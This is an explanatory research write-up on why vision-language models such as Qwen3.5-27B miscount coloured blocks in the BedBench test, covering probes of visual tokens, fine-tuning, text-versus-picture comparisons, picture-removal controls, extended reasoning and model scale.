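Another possibility is that the vision encoder loses information about the blocks. Le-Duc and colleagues tested this by training a probe on the visual tokens that Qwen3.5-27B's language part receives. The probe got every count right for 65.0% of the objects, while the model did so for only 3.0%. A fixed answer would have been right for almost none of them, so the probe must have used information from the pictures.

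An earlier version of the probe nearly led to the opposite conclusion, because it never got more than 3.5% of the objects completely right with any encoder. It averaged the tokens in each picture and was trained on only about 80 objects at a time. The better probe kept the tokens separate, and its score rose from 28.0% with 200 training objects to 49.7% with 400 and 65.0% with 800. The score was still rising at 800, so the tokens may contain more information than the probe could extract.

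But the probe learned from 800 labelled objects how to combine the two views, so its success doesn't show that the model had already combined them. Another readout, applied to the encoder's output, got 77.0% of the objects right by giving each token an amount for each colour and adding these up, without comparing tokens across the two pictures. A system can therefore get most of the counts right without explicitly matching blocks between the pictures, if it learns how much each visible piece should contribute.

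*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Pang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between seeing and counting on Go boards. A small model trained to count up to 49 black stones in pictures and up to 99 characters in text counted perfectly within those limits but got every picture with 50 to 99 stones wrong. A probe of its vision encoder still found the right number, even with 120 stones. The model could also often tell whether a picture and a text contained the same number of items when it couldn't name the number.

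They also edited the signals, which the BedBench probe did not do. When they masked the tokens of one to five stones, the model's count fell by exactly that many. So the model used these signals to count, at least for the numbers it had practised. Their explanation, that the model never learned to connect large visual quantities to number words, doesn't fit BedBench well. Most colours there have only one or two blocks, and Qwen3.5-27B counted that many accurately on the flat tiles.

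### What fine-tuning shows about a missing ability

If the visual tokens contain enough information, training the language part alone should improve the counts. Le-Duc and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on 800 new objects with correct answers, leaving the vision encoder and its connection to the language part unchanged. The share of objects for which the model got every count right rose from 3.0% to 68.6%, so most of the original failures can't have happened because the encoder discarded the blocks.

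It is less clear whether the model had the ability all along. Training on examples can bring out an ability a model already has or teach it a new one, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a general framework for this question. If a handful of examples had been enough, that would suggest the model only needed to learn what the task required. But it went through 800 examples three times, and the researchers didn't report how it did with fewer.

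Another check suggests that misunderstanding the task did not cause the failures. The original prompt included a sample answer for an object with 28 blocks, far more than any object in the test. Replacing it with a sample answer for an object of typical size raised the share of fully correct answers from 3.0% to only 5.0%.

The gains also carried over only partly to related questions about the same kind of object. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 69.6% on the number of different colours, from 18.0% to 35.0% on the most common colours, and from 55.2% to 62.4% on whether touching blocks share a colour. If the model had learned to list every block and its colour, it should have improved more on the most common colours, since that answer follows directly from the counts. The training probably taught a narrower skill, so the untrained model lacked at least a reliable way to get counts from these pictures.

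### Counts that the model doesn't use

The weak gain on the most common colours could mean that the trained model was bad at comparing numbers. To test this, the researchers replaced the pictures with the counts written as text.

| What the trained model received | Most common colours right |
|---|---|
| The pictures | 35.0% |
| Its own counts as text | 74.2% |
| The correct counts as text | 99.0% |

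The model often contradicted its own counts. For example, it might report three red blocks, two blue and one green, then look at the same pictures and name blue as the most common colour. Even when all its counts were right, it named the most common colours correctly only 40.8% of the time from the pictures, compared with 99.4% from the text. So it could compare counts, but it wasn't using correct ones when it answered from the pictures.

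*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) generalizes this method. It measures how a model performs on a task when given no answers, correct answers, or wrong answers to the earlier steps. The first two conditions correspond to the model's scores of 35.0% and 99.0%.

The model may have been inconsistent partly because it had to answer without extended reasoning. The text supplied the intermediate result. The experiment would be more informative if the trained model had also been allowed to count before answering. But reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem, because the four frontier models reasoned at length and still scored only 24% to 37% on the most common colours. Their answers agreed with their own counts for 39.0% of the objects.

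People weren't perfectly consistent either. They scored 93.3% on counting the blocks of each colour and 76.7% on naming the most common colours, but with only 30 answers to each question, the gap could be due to chance.

### Removing the pictures

A model can also get questions right without using the pictures. Le-Duc and colleagues gave three of the open models the same questions without pictures. On symmetrical outlines, none of the three scored lower without the pictures, and all scored 56% to 58% either way. When asked for the number of levels, all three answered "three" every time and were right for 43% of the objects.

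The best model answered 90.0% of the questions about tall columns correctly, compared with 63.3% for people, but always answering "no" would have scored 77%. The models' lead over people on fitting an object in a box is more convincing, because without pictures Gemma 4 31B fell from 76.0% to 50.0%, the score expected from guessing.

The most extreme case came from a multiple-choice version of counting all the blocks. The five options were in order of size, and the right one was always in the middle. Gemma 4 31B scored 78% with the pictures. Without them it scored 100%, because it chose the third option every time.

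Removing the picture can also reveal a model that uses it the wrong way round. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* replaced images with plain grey ones in questions about where one object is relative to another. Guessing between the two possible directions would score 50%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B got these results:

| Direction | Real image | Grey image |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 82% | 49% |
| Above or below | 59% | 60% |
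| In front or behind | 31% | 45% |

The model used the image to tell left from right but ignored it for above and below, where it mostly answered "above". A probe of the model's internal signals was still more accurate for above and below (94%) than for the other two pairs, because this habit was easy to detect. For front and behind, the image made the model's answers worse, apparently because it picked up a real depth cue and drew the opposite conclusion. A score of 31% therefore doesn't mean that the model failed to take in the image.

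*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) asks open-ended questions about what images and videos imply, such as whether a car would fit between two others. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6% when the images and videos were removed, as it should on a test whose answers depend on them. Most of the correct answers it still gave were guesses on questions with two possible answers.

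Removing the pictures reveals little about BedBench's colour counts, because the three models hardly ever succeeded even with the pictures, scoring 0% to 4% with them and 0% without.

### More reasoning and larger models

Extended reasoning raised the twelve open models' average score by about 14 points on counting the different colours and on fitting an object in a box, but lowered it by 9 points on counting all the blocks. On counting the blocks of each colour, the average rose from 0.7% to 1.0%.

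Allowing more reasoning tokens didn't change the pattern. For the two largest standard models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, accuracy at counting the colours rose from 49.0% without reasoning to 59.2% with up to 2,048 reasoning tokens, then levelled off. Accuracy at counting all the blocks fell from 37.4% without reasoning to 19.8% with up to 4,096 reasoning tokens.

Le-Duc and colleagues also read 65 samples of written reasoning from seven models. They found a misreading of the picture in 42 of the 44 samples that ended in a wrong answer, and the models often kept reasoning from it without looking for the mistake. This is compatible with the probe result, because a model that fails to use what its encoder supplies will also describe the blocks wrongly.

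Larger models did better on six of the thirteen tasks. Accuracy on the number of colours rose from 6.0% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 45.2% for the 27-billion-parameter one, and accuracy on tall columns rose from 47.6% to 89.6%. Accuracy on the number of blocks of each colour, however, rose only from 0% to 3.0%. Probes for the number of colours, the number of levels and the total number of blocks worked about equally well on the smallest and largest encoders, so the larger models seem to have improved mainly by making better use of similar visual information.

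### Reading, use and the unexplained part

Qwen3.5-27B got every count right for 3 of the 100 objects, while the probe recovered every count from the visual tokens for about 65. The model therefore made mistakes on at least about 62 objects whose counts the probe could recover, or about 64% of its 97 errors. In these cases, the language part of the model received enough information but didn't turn it into correct counts.

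At most 36% of the errors could then come from information the encoder lost, and probably fewer, because the probe was still improving with more training. The controls revealed only one clear reading error, which was confusing gold with yellow. This error also appears with the flat tiles, where nothing is hidden and there is only one picture.

In the failures of use, the model may be failing to separate blocks that partly hide one another, to recognize the same block in two pictures, or both. The flat tiles removed both difficulties at once, and fine-tuning could have improved either skill, so neither result shows which one is missing. *OneScene-Bench* gives some reason to suspect that the model fails to match views, but it tested different models and used photographs. Matching views and working out a partly hidden shape are spatial skills, so a failure of use here may well be a lack of spatial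 ability, even though the model can count and compare.

These experiments do not show why the four frontier models failed, because the separate questions, the tiles, the probes, the fine-tuning and the missing pictures all involved only open models.
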